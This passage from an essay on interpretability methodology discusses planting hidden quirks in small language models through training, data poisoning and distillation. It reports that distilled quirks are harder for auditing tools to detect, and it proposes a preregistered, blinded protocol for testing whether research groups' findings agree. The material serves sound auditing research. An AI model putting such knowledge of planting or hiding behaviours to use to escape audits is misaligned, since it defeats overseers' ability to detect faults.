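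Models trained in different ways may also differ in how strongly they show the behaviour, and a stronger behaviour is easier to find. Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, including mentioning submarines in military contexts, in two small language models. To control for differences in strength, they adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. How easily interpretability methods found the quirk still varied widely, and no training method consistently made it easiest or hardest to find.

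More realistic ways of planting a quirk often made it harder to find. One was to work the quirk into the data the model's developers had used for ordinary training. The other was distillation, in which a new model learns the quirk by imitating the ordinary-looking answers of a model that already has it. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41 per cent of the time in the directly trained models but only 16 per cent in the distilled ones. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the text used to plant a quirk directly has an unnatural style, which a distilled model doesn't inherit.

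A shared recipe for planting behaviours can be a common cause of agreement between groups. If three groups plant behaviours in the same way and all find them with the same method, their agreement may show only that the method can detect the traces this recipe leaves.

Natural behaviours may not always be harder to find. Szablewski and colleagues used models with about a billion parameters, and nobody knows which planted behaviours most resemble a large model's natural ones. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes several measures of realism and finds that they correlate with auditors' performance. It doesn't show that realism causes the differences in performance, and it warns that researchers could end up optimising for the measures.

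Natural behaviours may also differ in kind from planted ones. Someone who plants a behaviour can describe it in a sentence that an auditor can guess, whereas a model's natural faults may be loosely related tendencies with no single correct description. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) acknowledges that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will help with natural ones.

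That study also uses counterfactual experiments, which can test explanations of behaviour that nobody planted. If an explanation implies that a model refused a request because of one phrase, researchers can remove the phrase and see whether the model still refuses. They can then measure how much a tool improves predictions of such changes. But correct predictions don't prove that the tool has identified the internal mechanism.

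### A protocol for testing a convergence

A field that wanted its agreement to count as evidence could organise a test along these lines.

1. **State the claim.** The organisers write down what the method is supposed to do, for which models, and what result would count against it. "Matryoshka autoencoders reduce feature absorption in language models with over a billion parameters" is specific enough to fail, whereas "matryoshka autoencoders work" is not.

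2. **Register the tests.** Before anyone has results, the organisers fix the models, the scores, the baseline and the number of settings each team may try. For a claim about finding hidden behaviours, the models should include several kinds of planting, among them distillation. Some should have nothing planted but equally long training on harmless text, so that signs of extra training don't give the answer away. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) points out that feedback at this stage is especially useful when experiments need expensive computing. Good reviewers are scarce, as *HARK Side of Deep Learning* concedes in its own proposal for review without results, so it makes sense to start with claims that other people intend to rely on.

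3. **Give teams different tools.** The organisers assign the tools at random, with at least two teams for each, because otherwise a good team could make a poor tool look effective. Some teams should have only the baseline. If AI agents take the place of people, they should run on different underlying models, since agents that share a model are likely to share its mistakes.

4. **Keep the teams apart.** Teams have no contact until they have submitted their answers, and they don't know how many of the models contain something to find. They can then review one another's methods with the results hidden, as the football analysts did. Any revised answers should appear alongside the originals, because teams that have read one another's methods are no longer fully independent.

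5. **Publish every result.** This includes wrong answers, underlying scores and the number of teams that dropped out. In the football project, 77 researchers expressed interest, 33 teams submitted a first analysis and 29 submitted a final one. Because Silberzahn and colleagues reported all three figures, readers know that four teams which submitted a first analysis are missing from the final results.
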